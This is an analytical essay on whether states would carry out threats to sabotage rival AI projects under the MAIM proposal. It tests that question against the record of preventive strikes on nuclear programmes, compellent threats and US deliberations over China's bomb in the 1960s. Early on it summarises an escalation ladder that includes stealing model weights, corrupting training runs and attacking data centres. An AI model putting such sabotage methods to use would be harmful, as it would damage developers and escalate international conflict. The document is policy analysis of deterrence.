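# The Historical Record of Preventive Strikes and Threatened Escalation, as Evidence on Threats to Sabotage AI Projects

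## Threats to sabotage AI projects and how to score whether threats are carried out

A preventive strike is an attack on a state that is not about to attack, meant to stop it from becoming more dangerous later. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is a standard example. Such strikes have usually targeted nuclear programmes, as have the sabotage, ultimatums and sanctions that governments have tried instead. Since 2025 some strategists have argued that AI projects will be the next targets. They expect great powers to sabotage, or as a last resort bomb, a rival's project before it can give that rival dominance, and they expect governments that foresee this to hold back from starting such a project. But a threat of sabotage deters only if its target expects the threatener to act, and the best evidence on that is what states have done after making comparable threats.

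### The MAIM proposal

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper concerns AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual work. They argue that a state that builds such a system could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and endanger everyone, so other states have a motive to disable the project before it is finished. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and the acts of sabotage maiming attacks.

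They also hold that this standoff is already the default and needs no treaty. Large AI systems are trained in data centres full of specialised chips, and these centres are easy to spot and damage. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies or hackers could still get in. So a government seeking dominance should expect rivals to sabotage its project before it is finished. This argument concerns rivals' means and motive, though, and is little evidence of what they actually do. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, asked why, export controls aside, nobody was already threatening or sabotaging AI projects to stop them.

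Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible attacks on a ladder of escalation. The lowest rung is espionage, such as reading developers' workplace messages, hacking their phones and laptops, and watching their buildings. It does no damage but helps a state identify targets. The second rung is covert sabotage. An attacker might steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system), spoil a training run so that the finished model performs poorly, or make chips fail more often than they should. Training is unpredictable even without interference, so sabotage can pass for an ordinary failure. The third rung is overt cyberattacks that delete code or disable a data centre or the power plant that supplies it. The fourth is physical attacks on the same targets, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think are probably unnecessary. The highest rung is wider hostilities, meaning a large-scale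 attack on many data centres or threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Washington think tanks have begun to discuss similar options with the roles reversed. Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at human level across a wide range of tasks. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes ranks cyber sabotage as less likely to bring large-scale retaliation and missiles and bombs as the most dangerous choice. The headline presents a list of options as a proposal, a small example of how reporting can exaggerate threats.

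### Prevention in place of retaliation

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side could absorb an attack and still destroy the attacker, but the two are less alike than their names suggest. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, objects that MAIM "inverts" MAD's logic because it relies on first strikes to maintain stability, while MAD kept the peace by ensuring that neither side could profit from striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this difference in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, where they describe a state disrupting a rival's project when it looks like an imminent threat, rather than waiting to retaliate against an attack.

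A little algebra shows why this matters. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out the decision of a nuclear state that is considering a first strike. Let π be the probability that the strike wipes out the enemy's arsenal, V the prize if it does, D the damage if it does not, and I the upfront cost of acting. Striking and waiting are equally attractive when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so the prize must reach

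V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

before a strike makes sense. Take invented values of D = 100 and I = 1. With an even chance of success the prize must be worth 102. With a one-in-ten chance it must be worth 910, and with one in a hundred, 10,000. An arsenal that can survive a first strike pushes π towards zero and the required prize towards infinity, and a state that waits also survives.

In the paper's model of an AGI race, waiting loses that appeal. The state that comes second has no second strike, and if the leader loses control of its system, the second state is ruined too. The model covers the choice to race first rather than the choice to sabotage, but the point about waiting applies to both. That point also assumes that AGI brings total domination. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think it is far from clear that such domination is possible, but add that rivals might take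 extreme preventive action anyway if they believed it was.

A state acts preemptively when it uses force because it believes an enemy attack is imminent, and preventively when it uses force to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later, with no attack imminent. Descriptions of MAIM have used both terms. The original paper defines it by "preventive sabotage", while a short version, TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, uses "preemptive sabotage". Hendrycks and Khoja also call it preemption, comparing it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Under the definitions above, both that action and MAIM are preventive. A training run is not an imminent attack, even if it may produce an alarming model. The relevant precedents are therefore mostly attacks on unfinished programmes, and cases of imminent attack matter mainly for what they show about misreading a rival.

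### Delaney's three premises

Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy broke the MAIM argument into parts that one can check separately. In December 2025 Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, took the United States as the leader and China as the potential saboteur, for simplicity, and put a probability on each of three premises:

1. China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence: about 70%.
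2. Given that, China will carry out maiming attacks: about 60%.
3. Given both, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war: about 60%.

Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about a 25% chance that the MAIM dynamic slows AI development by at least six months. Delaney describes the premises as largely independent, but they do influence one another. For example, Beijing has less reason to attack if it expects Washington to hit back hard. The multiplication does not require independence, because each probability already assumes that the earlier premises hold.

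History offers little evidence on the first premise, which concerns what Chinese leaders will come to believe about an unprecedented technology, but it bears directly on the other two. The second concerns whether a state that feels gravely threatened by a rival's programme will attack it, a choice governments have faced many times. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that states fearing a rival's decisive advantage have resorted to preventive war, but gives reasons to doubt that this would happen again: policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, destroying a rival's programme may not be feasible, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. The third premise concerns whether a state under attack or threat gives up what it was building, and past targets have responded in different ways.

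The historical record could change the total substantially. With the first premise held at 70%, the product would rise to about 57% if history justified 90% for each of the other two, and fall to about 6% if it justified only 30% for each. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, but most of the uncertainty in Delaney's figure comes from the premises for which historical evidence exists.

Delaney counts the second premise as true only if the attacks delay American AI development by six months or more. A sabotage campaign that caused a three-month delay would show that China was willing to act, but the premise would still count as false. Any precedent therefore has to be read separately for the state's willingness to act and for the effect of its action.

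### What makes a threat believable

A deterrent threat is meant to stop someone from starting an action, while a compellent threat is meant to make someone change or undo what they are already doing. Compellence is usually harder, because the target has to publicly give up something it already has. A threat against an AI project can start as deterrent and become compellent. Hendrycks most wants to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. But research is automated gradually, so a rival may notice only afterward that the project has crossed this red line (the stated act that is supposed to bring a response). The threat would then have to make the project stop something it had already started.

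In MIRI's framework, whether a target believes a threat depends on the threatener's capability, meaning the technical means to carry it out, and its will, meaning the resolve to do so despite the harm to itself. MIRI also distinguishes denial, which makes the forbidden act likely to fail (as wrecking a training run would), from punishment, which leaves the offender worse off even if the act succeeds (as sanctions do). The lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder are denial and the top rung is partly punishment, so air strikes on reactors and tariff threats are relevant precedents for different parts of the ladder.

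Because verbal commitments are easy to make, governments look for costly signals, which are acts that a bluffer would find too expensive to imitate. Patell and Guest give the example of mobilising troops in a crisis, which shows resolve because it is expensive and also improves the state's position if fighting starts. A government can also tie its hands, for instance by making a public commitment that would embarrass it only if it backed down. Patell and Guest discuss these tools as ways for the United States to promise restraint, but they work just as well for threats. Repeating threats without acting on them makes them less credible. Delaney points out that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, and that Washington might mistake a serious one for another bluff. He proposes climbing an escalation ladder, since a state that has already carried out small attacks is easier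 to believe when it threatens larger ones.

### Four ways to be wrong

A government that threatens an attack must decide whether its rival's programme is dangerous, and the rival must decide whether the threat is serious. Either government can overestimate or underestimate the danger it faces.

| Error | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False positive about the danger | A state believes in a dangerous programme or imminent attack that does not exist | In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that Iraq no longer had |
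| False negative about the danger | A state fails to see, or to act on, a programme or attack that is real | In October 1973 Israeli military intelligence rated war unlikely until just before Egypt and Syria attacked |
| False positive about the threat | The target believes a threat that the threatener would not have carried out | Invented: a government shuts a data centre for fear of a strike that the rival's leaders had privately ruled out |
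| False negative about the threat | The target dismisses a threat and the threatener carries it out | In 1950 the United States discounted China's warnings over Korea, and Chinese troops entered the war |

The third example is invented because a government that gets its way by bluffing has no motive to admit it, so real cases rarely become known unless an archive opens. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* describes a possible AI version of the fourth error, in which China threatens maiming strikes and the United States mistakes the threat for a bluff.

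A rival's mistake about how dangerous a project is can also lead the government running it to misjudge the threat. A government that knows its project is harmless has good reason to think nobody will bomb it, but that reason no longer holds if the rival's intelligence service has concluded that the project is dangerous.

When few suspected projects are dangerous, even fairly accurate intelligence can produce more false alarms than correct warnings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 suspected project in 10 is dangerous, and that an intelligence service flags 80% of the dangerous projects and 20% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 suspected projects, 100 are dangerous, and the service flags 80 of them. It also flags 180 of the 900 harmless ones. Only 80 of the 260 flagged projects, about 31%, are dangerous. A state that struck every flagged project would hit 180 harmless ones and miss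 20 dangerous ones.

Better detection alone barely helps. If the service caught every dangerous project but still flagged 20% of the harmless ones, the share of flagged projects that were dangerous would rise only to about 36%. To raise that share to half while catching 80% of dangerous projects, the service would have to cut false alarms from 20% to about 9%. The base rate matters more than either. If half of all suspected projects were dangerous, 80% of those the original service flagged would be dangerous.

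### Counting threats

Follow-through means carrying out a threatened action after the target defies the demand attached to it. The follow-through rate is the share of defied threats that are carried out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that states make 100 threats. Targets obey 40 and defy 60, and the threateners carry out 30 of the 60, so the follow-through rate is 50%.

Dividing the 30 strikes by all 100 threats gives 30%, but as a measure of how many threats were serious, this assumes that every threat that worked was a bluff. That is a strong assumption, because nobody knows what would have happened if those 40 targets had refused. The share of threats that the threateners were ready to carry out could be anywhere from 30%, if all 40 were bluffs, to 70%, if none were, and the count of strikes can't narrow this range.

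Threats that work are never tested, and some targets are never threatened at all. This selection effect can bias the 50% rate in either direction. Targets presumably defy threats more often when they suspect a bluff, so bluffs may be overrepresented among defied threats, and 50% would then be too low for threats in general. But a state that bluffs only against timid opponents may never get caught, and then 50% would be too high. Targets that can retaliate hard may be missing from the record because rivals prefer not to threaten them. That is a serious gap for AI, since the two leading countries are both nuclear powers.

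If MAIM worked, there would be few attacks to count. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a "Threat of Sabotage" world in which the threat alone could keep AI progress slow. An observer who saw no attacks in that world might conclude that states never attack AI projects. Delaney's estimate has a similar problem. His second premise requires attacks that cause a delay, but if Washington held back because it expected them, MAIM would have succeeded completely without any attacks taking place.

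Even when a threat is defied, it can be hard to score whether it was carried out, because the response may be late or partial. If a government warns that it will bomb a facility, does nothing for nine years and then bombs it, the score depends on how long a delay is allowed, and a long enough limit would count many bluffs as threats carried out. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. If someone had publicly threatened to wreck the plant, it would be hard to say whether Stuxnet carried out that threat. The fair approach is to fix the deadline and the threatened act before looking at the outcome, and to record a smaller response as partial rather than as full or none.

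Sometimes a threat is hard to score because the demand is unclear. In March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and later it threatened a $30 billion Stargate data centre there, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026). The threatened strike did not occur, but this counts as a failure to follow through only if Iran attached a demand and its opponents defied it. The earlier attacks show that a state at war will hit data centres, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a state would do so in peacetime to stop a rival's AI project.

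Covert attacks, which make up most of MAIM's early rungs, are the hardest to score. A successful one can pass for an accident or faulty hardware, so a threat that was carried out may look as if it was dropped. A real accident can also give a government a reputation for sabotage it did not commit. Secret sabotage without a prior threat does not count as follow-through, but it still counts as evidence for Delaney's second premise.

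## How often states strike, threaten and follow through

Political scientists have collected two sets of cases that bear on Delaney's second and third premises. One covers attacks on nuclear facilities and plans for attacks that never happened. The other covers military threats in disputes of all kinds, most of them unrelated to weapons programmes. Neither set gives a follow-through rate directly, but both are detailed enough for rough estimates.

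### Attacks on nuclear programmes

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) tried to collect every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country that had no nuclear weapons. "Seriously considered" covers very different degrees of commitment. Fuhrmann's survey *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, which extends the history to early 2012, includes an Indian raid that the prime minister had approved. It also includes a case from the 1970s in which the United States declined a Soviet request for help in attacking a South African plant.

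The table sorts the cases in that survey and counts an attacker's repeated raids in one conflict as one case. It leaves out American and Israeli plans against Iran because both governments were still deciding in 2012.

| Type of case | Attacker and target |
|---|---|
| Attack during a war | Britain and its allies on the Norwegian heavy-water plant that supplied Germany's programme (1942–44); Iran on Iraq's Osirak reactor (1980); Iraq on Iran's unfinished Bushehr power plant (from 1984); the United States on Iraq (1991) |
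| Attack outside a war | Israel on Osirak (1981); the United States on Iraq (1993); the United States and Britain on Iraq (1998); Israel on Syria (2007) |
| Considered, no attack | The United States on China (early 1960s); Egypt on Israel (1967); the Soviet Union on South Africa (1970s); India on Pakistan (1982, 1984 and 1986–87); Pakistan on India (1984); South Korea on North Korea (1991); the United States on North Korea (1994) |

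A strike rate is the number of attacks divided by the total number of attacks and abandoned plans. It depends heavily on what counts as a case.

| Counting rule | Attacks | Abandoned plans | Strike rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every raid counts separately | 16 | 9 | 64% |
| Each case in the table above counts once | 8 | 9 | 47% |
| Only attacks outside a war count | 4 | 9 | 31% |
| As in the previous row, but with one case per pair of states and without the 1993 and 1998 attacks on Iraq | 2 | 7 | 22% |

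The rate in the top row is too high, because it counts every raid but counts a cancelled plan only once. The bottom row comes closest to MAIM, which would mean attacking an unfinished programme in peacetime. It excludes the 1993 and 1998 attacks on Iraq because the United States had already defeated Iraq in war and the attacks took place during disputes over United Nations inspections. That leaves the attacks on Osirak and the Syrian reactor, both by Israel. The 22% may therefore reflect Israeli policy more than how states generally behave. Adding Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 would raise the rate to 30%, but Israel would still be the attacker in every case.

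All four figures are probably too high, since governments can hide an abandoned plan much more easily than a strike. If there are as many secret abandoned plans as known ones, the 31% in the third row falls to 18%.

None of this measures how often states follow through on threats. Fuhrmann calls the Israeli raids of 1981 and 2007 bolts from the blue, and a state that wants surprise has good reason to avoid issuing an ultimatum. The strike rate is evidence about whether states are willing to attack, which is Delaney's second premise, but it shows little about whether a target should believe a state that threatens to attack.

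### India's plans against Kahuta

Of the abandoned plans, India's came closest to an attack. In the 1980s Pakistan was enriching uranium at Kahuta, and India considered destroying the plant in a joint operation with Israel. Indira Gandhi pursued the idea in 1982 and 1984, and Rajiv Gandhi returned to it in 1986–87. Indira Gandhi approved a strike, but India called it off at the last minute, partly because, according to Fuhrmann, officials in New Delhi expected international condemnation. Pakistani officials were meanwhile considering attacks on Indian nuclear installations, and Fuhrmann thinks a raid on Kahuta could well have started a war.

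Kahuta counts as an abandoned plan in every row above, but for a time India had decided to attack. A Pakistani leader who learned of that decision and expected an attack would have been right about India's intentions but wrong about the outcome. An intelligence service that looks for approved plans will raise some such false alarms however good its sources are.

### Which programmes draw attacks

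Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a state was more likely to attack another country's nuclear programme, or consider doing so, if the two had fought before, if the other country was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policies diverged. All three conditions make a rival's bomb look more threatening. Israel had fought Iraq in 1948 and 1973 before it bombed Iraq's reactor. It did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, although Algeria was hostile and may have wanted a bomb. Fuhrmann attributes this partly to the fact that Israel and Algeria had never fought a major war against each other.

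In 2020, Fox and colleagues reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code and got the same estimate for the effect of past conflict, 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. The estimate is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But rerunning the analysis doesn't test whether the original researchers classified their cases correctly, and with so few attacks, classifying a handful of cases differently could change the result a good deal.

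None of the non-nuclear states attacked in Fuhrmann's survey was a democracy, although Australia, Britain, France and India, all democracies, considered building a bomb or built one. The target in Delaney's scenario is the United States, also a democracy, so one of the three conditions would not be met.

Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. If that holds for AI, threatening to retaliate would not protect a data centre. But the finding fits the individual cases poorly. India gave up its raid partly for fear of condemnation, and the United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because officials judged the military consequences too severe.

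How the cases are grouped may explain the conflict. A state that plans an attack and drops it for fear of retaliation still goes into the data as having considered one. To the extent that the analysis pools plans with attacks, it can show that fear doesn't stop governments from considering a strike, but not that fear has no effect on the final decision. Fuhrmann's later survey says that bad consequences for the attacker can deter an attack, but notes that many such factors had no significant effect in the statistics. The case histories seem to be the better guide to how fear affects the final decision.

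### Targets with nuclear weapons

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and states have almost never attacked the nuclear facilities of a nuclear-armed country. Fuhrmann's survey contains one example, from the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site. None landed near it.

Outside war, the record contains only proposals to attack nuclear-armed states. Some members of the American elite called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union seriously considered attacking Chinese nuclear facilities in 1969. Libya hoped to hit Dimona after the Osirak raid but could not interest Iraq or the Soviet Union in helping. None of the three cases led to a peacetime strike. Three cases are weak evidence, since even if states attacked half of the nuclear-armed targets they considered, there would be a one-in-eight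 chance of seeing no attack in three. Still, these cases are the part of the record most like a contest between Washington and Beijing.

### What the attacks achieved

Delaney's second premise requires an attack that causes a delay of at least six months. Fuhrmann, drawing on joint work with Kreps, concludes that past attacks delayed nuclear weapons programmes. Across the 16 raids from 1942 to 2007, peacetime attacks caused modest delays and wartime raids caused shorter ones. In November 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the Norwegian heavy-water plant and set back production by a few months, which would fall short of Delaney's threshold. In 1991 many American bombs missed their targets in Iraq, and some nuclear facilities survived partly because the United States did not know they existed or where they were.

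Attacks delayed a programme most when it was still far from producing a weapon. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each depended on one main facility, so a single raid could do serious damage. But an early attack is the hardest to justify under international law, because no threat is imminent, and it is likely to draw the most condemnation. The attacker must also rely on a forecast of what the programme will become.

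### How often intelligence misjudged the danger

Forecasts of this kind have a poor record. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery-Amo examined American intelligence on 16 countries suspected of seeking the bomb, from wartime Germany to Iraq in the 1990s. According to Koch's *Weapons grade*, a 2010 article in the University of Chicago's magazine, the United States overestimated the nuclear capabilities of nine of them, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. Montgomery-Amo blames politics for many of the errors, because analysts' conclusions tended to follow existing policy. For example, warnings about North Korea became more ominous in the early 2000s as its relations with Washington worsened.

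Nine of the 16 estimates (56%) were too high, but that is not the false positive rate, because overestimating a real programme's progress is a smaller error than believing in a programme that does not exist. The other seven estimates were not all correct either, since *Misunderestimation* (2006), an earlier conference paper on the same question, found that the United States had underestimated some countries' progress. The 16 were also all countries that someone suspected, so they cannot be used to calculate how often analysts correctly dismissed a harmless one. A government deciding whether to bomb a suspected project would need that figure to work out its chance of hitting the wrong target.

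Assessments of these warnings can also change with time. In 2010 Montgomery-Amo doubted the American claim that North Korea had stepped up its nuclear effort by enriching uranium. That November North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall of centrifuges at Yongbyon, which made the old warnings seem considerably more accurate.

### Threats and whether targets obeyed

The main source on threats is Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011), which covers 210 episodes. In each, a state explicitly demanded that another state change something material and threatened force if it refused. The episodes include bluffs, because a target cannot tell at the time which threats are sincere. They exclude threats of sanctions and threats between states already at war.

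Sechser also excludes warnings against acts that have not yet begun. He therefore omits China's 1950 warning to the United States, which Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, delivered before American troops had entered North Korea. The same rule would exclude a warning not to start a training run, but not a demand to shut one down.

Targets complied in full in 87 of the 210 episodes, or 41%. Sechser compares this with success rates of 59% and 50% in two studies of deterrent threats made to protect another country. The gap fits the common view that compellence is harder than deterrence, but Sechser treats the comparison as tentative because states may choose to make the two kinds of threat in different situations.

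Challengers with higher military spending than their target got full compliance 36% of the time, compared with 60% for other challengers. Sechser (2010) suggests in *Goliath's Curse* that weak states may resist powerful ones because giving in could earn them a reputation as easy targets for further demands. A government threatened over its AI projects could have the same worry, that closing one data centre would lead its rival to demand more.

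Threats accompanied by troop movements or other displays of force succeeded half the time, while those without them succeeded only one time in eight. Post and Sechser used newer data to examine why in *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining*, and concluded that mobilisation probably works by shifting the local military balance rather than by making it politically embarrassing for leaders to back down. If they are right, a state that wants its threats of sabotage believed would gain more from having the means of attack in place than from public vows.

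Success rates depend on definitions too. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) reanalysed the same threats in *Standoffs* and counted a success only if the target gave in completely and the challenger used no force. That lowers the rate to about 30%. The Stimson Center's *Military Coercion and US Foreign Policy* (2020), which covers American efforts from 1991 to 2018, found about as many successes as failures.

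### How often force followed defiance

Sechser recorded whether the challenger used force but published no table showing how often it did so after the target refused. The cases in *Standoffs* allow a rough count for the United States, which appears 11 times among the failed threats by nuclear-armed states between 1945 and 2001.

After seven of those refusals, the United States used substantial force: against North Vietnam from 1964, Cambodia in 1975 over the captured ship *Mayaguez*, Panama in 1989, Iraq in 1991 and 1998, Serbia in 1999 and Afghanistan in 2001. It clearly did not follow through in 1968, when North Korea seized the *Pueblo* and kept its crew for most of the year.

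The other three cases are arguable. After Iran refused to release the American embassy hostages, the United States tried and failed to rescue them but did not attack the country. In 1998 it fired missiles at Osama bin Laden's camps in Afghanistan but did not go to war with the Taliban for refusing to hand him over. The Bosnian Serbs rejected a peace plan in 1993, and NATO waited until 1995 to bomb them heavily. The follow-through rate is 64% if none of the three counts as following through and 91% if all of them do.

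Even the lower figure is high, but it may be a poor guide to threats against AI projects. Some governments issue an ultimatum after deciding to fight, hoping for a refusal that will justify the war. Sechser gives Austria's demands on Serbia in July 1914 as an example. Such threats raise the follow-through rate, but they aren't evidence that a government that would rather not fight will do so when defied. In addition, all 11 targets were far weaker than the United States, and none had nuclear weapons.

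### Threats by and against nuclear powers

Having nuclear weapons did not make a state's threats more successful. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that threats by nuclear-armed states succeeded 20% of the time, and threats by other states 32%. After they adjusted for differences such as conventional strength and what was at stake, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Harder demands don't seem to explain the nuclear powers' lower success rate, since 51% of their demands concerned territory or leadership, the issues on which states resist most, compared with 72% of other states' demands.

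Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, are less dismissive of nuclear threats. They argue that states often consider each other's nuclear weapons before deciding whether to enter a crisis, so a nuclear advantage may not show in the crises that follow. When states have not done so, a large advantage in the ability to inflict nuclear damage should help. They still find that nuclear compellence succeeds only about 30% of the time.

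For AI, who the target is probably matters more. Sechser and Fuhrmann list only seven threats by one nuclear-armed state against another. Four failed. The Soviet Union made three of these against China, two in 1969 and one in 1979, and India made the other against Pakistan in 2001. None of the four led to anything larger than border fighting. This differs sharply from the American record against weaker states, although four cases are very few.

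The other three succeeded. In one, the Soviet Union demanded during the Suez crisis of 1956 that Britain withdraw its forces from the canal. In the other two, the United States demanded that the Soviet Union give up military projects in Cuba, first the missile sites in 1962 and then a submarine base under construction in 1970. These two are the closest precedents in the data for forcing a nuclear-armed rival to abandon a dangerous project. But both projects were on another country's territory, and Moscow lost far less by giving them up than it would have by closing a programme at home.

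## The Chinese nuclear programme, 1961 to 1969

China built its bomb at home, and two stronger powers considered destroying the programme. The United States debated an attack before the first Chinese test in October 1964, and the Soviet Union hinted at one in 1969, when China already had a few weapons. Neither attacked. This is the closest precedent for one great power stopping another from acquiring a decisive technology. Declassified records show the American side in unusual detail, but Soviet records are scarcer, so accounts of 1969 rely on memoirs, Chinese documents and the guesses of American officials.

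### American plans against the Chinese bomb

One adviser recalled that President John F. Kennedy thought a Chinese test would probably be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told the director of the CIA that Kennedy considered a nuclear China intolerable and wanted to be ready to act unless Beijing stopped. Bundy later dismissed the discussions of an attack as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used newly declassified documents to show that the discussions went further than Bundy said.

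In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, listed ways to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests. The list included propaganda, a naval blockade, sabotage, air strikes on nuclear sites, a South Korean invasion of North Korea and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. But General Curtis LeMay, the acting chairman, called overt force "unrealistic". China might sign under pressure and then break the ban, and an American attack without Soviet support risked retaliation and a wider war. The chiefs thought China might give in quickly if the Soviet Union cooperated with the United States.

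Kennedy was drawn to attacks that nobody could trace. William Foster, who ran the government's arms control agency, remembered the president musing about an "anonymous airplane" that would destroy the Chinese plants. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, mentioned an "accidental drop" on them in his diary account of a White House meeting on 21 June 1963. The State Department's official history omitted this passage, which appeared in Unredacted's blog post *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014).

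The Soviet Union had fallen out with China and stopped helping its nuclear programme, so Kennedy hoped the Soviets would work with him against the programme. Bundy raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in May 1963 but made no progress. In July Kennedy sent Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate a test ban, with instructions to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. He expected a nuclear-armed China to become "more restrained", because countries without such weapons shouted the loudest. According to Burr and Richelson, he also could not risk being caught plotting with Washington against another communist state.

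Taiwan was keener, and in September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of its leader, proposed sending commandos with American transport. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could be flown as far as the nuclear site at Baotou without being shot down, and he wanted no repeat of the Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba. By December, after Kennedy's assassination, the Joint Chiefs had a plan for conventional bombing, but it needed so many flights that they suggested looking into a nuclear attack instead.

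### What American intelligence got wrong

American analysts knew that China was building a bomb, but they wrongly assumed that the first one would use plutonium, as those of the other nuclear powers had. When a spy plane photographed Baotou in March 1963, they mistook a uranium-processing plant there for a plutonium reactor. The uranium for the bomb came from an enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which American officials thought had about 1,800 of the 4,000 stages it needed. The Lanzhou plant produced its first weapons-grade uranium in January 1964.

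A raid on Baotou would therefore have damaged one step in the supply chain and left the most important plant standing. The analysts also misjudged when China would test. In August 1964 they predicted that it would not do so before the end of the year. On 15 October, the day before the test, CIA scientists revised this to some time in the next six to eight months.

A simple division between real and imaginary programmes does not describe these mistakes well. The analysts were right that the programme existed, but they could have sent an attacker to the wrong place, and they overestimated how much time was left.

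### The State Department's case against an attack

Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's policy planning staff, made the most thorough argument against attacking. In a study of October 1963 he argued that a Chinese bomb would not alter the balance of power in Asia. Because American weapons could reach China but Chinese weapons could not reach the United States, Beijing would have every reason to avoid a nuclear war. It would want the bomb to deter attacks on its territory and to impress its neighbours.

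A second study, finished in April 1964, looked at the attack itself. The main benefit of an attack would be to remove a reason for India, and perhaps Japan, to build a bomb. But the United States might not know all the targets, and China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defences. Johnson thought an attack would delay China's programme by perhaps four or five years. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and much of the world would condemn the United States. He concluded that the danger from a Chinese bomb was too small to justify such risks, and that Washington should consider an attack only in response to major Chinese aggression.

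Four or five years is far longer than the six-month delay that Delaney's second premise requires. The premise would still have failed in 1964, because the stronger state did not think even a long delay justified a strike.

Bundy and a colleague complained that a summary of Johnson's thinking "defused the issue too much". The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* reports that Bundy also wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike, but Burr and Richelson say it is unclear whether he meant an attack or more study of one. George Rathjens of the arms control agency later objected that even a small Chinese arsenal mattered, because losing two or three major cities would hurt the United States far more than China.

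The headline of The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) gives Robert Johnson's work more credit than the documents support. The secretary of state, Dean Rusk, liked the first study and sent the president a short summary of its conclusions. There is no record that President Lyndon Johnson read the full report on an attack, and he had other reasons not to order one.

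### The decision not to strike

On 15 September 1964 Rusk, Bundy, the defence secretary and the CIA director agreed that it would be better to let China test a nuclear weapon than to launch an unprovoked attack alone. If fighting broke out with China for some other reason, they would reconsider. They also proposed asking Moscow once more about a joint warning or joint military action. The president approved these positions the same day. He was weeks from an election in which he was running as the peace candidate, and he wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam.

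Ten days later Bundy approached Dobrynin again. The ambassador took a Chinese bomb for granted and said it had no importance for either superpower. Burr and Richelson think this settled the debate over whether to attack. But the president had already rejected a unilateral strike, so the Soviet refusal ruled out only a joint one.

Washington never gave China an ultimatum. In August 1963 Kennedy said publicly that he would like to take "some steps" to make a nuclear China less likely, and a well-connected columnist wrote that autumn that the president meant to prevent it by whatever means. When a State Department official suggested in September 1964 that Rusk hint at an attack in a speech, Robert Johnson objected that this would warn the Chinese, frighten other countries and give Beijing an excuse for its programme. Because Washington stated no demand, it had no threat to carry out. The episode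 counts as an abandoned attack and provides no evidence on the follow-through rate.

### Whether restraint was a mistake

Kennedy feared what China would do with a bomb, and if that was the danger, the American decision not to attack looks correct. China announced on the day of its test that it would never use nuclear weapons first, and it did not attack its neighbours as he had feared. Burr and Richelson conclude that the forecasts of a cautious China were far more accurate than the worst-case fears, and that an attack would have done much more harm than good. The decision was still a false negative in the literal sense that the programme was real and Washington failed to act on it.

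The main argument that it was a mistake not to attack is that China's bomb encouraged other countries to build their own. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and Pakistan set out to match it, which led to the plans to bomb Kahuta described earlier. Robert Johnson had named India's reaction as a reason to attack. But an attack that delayed China's programme by four or five years might only have postponed India's decision, and Indian leaders had other motives.

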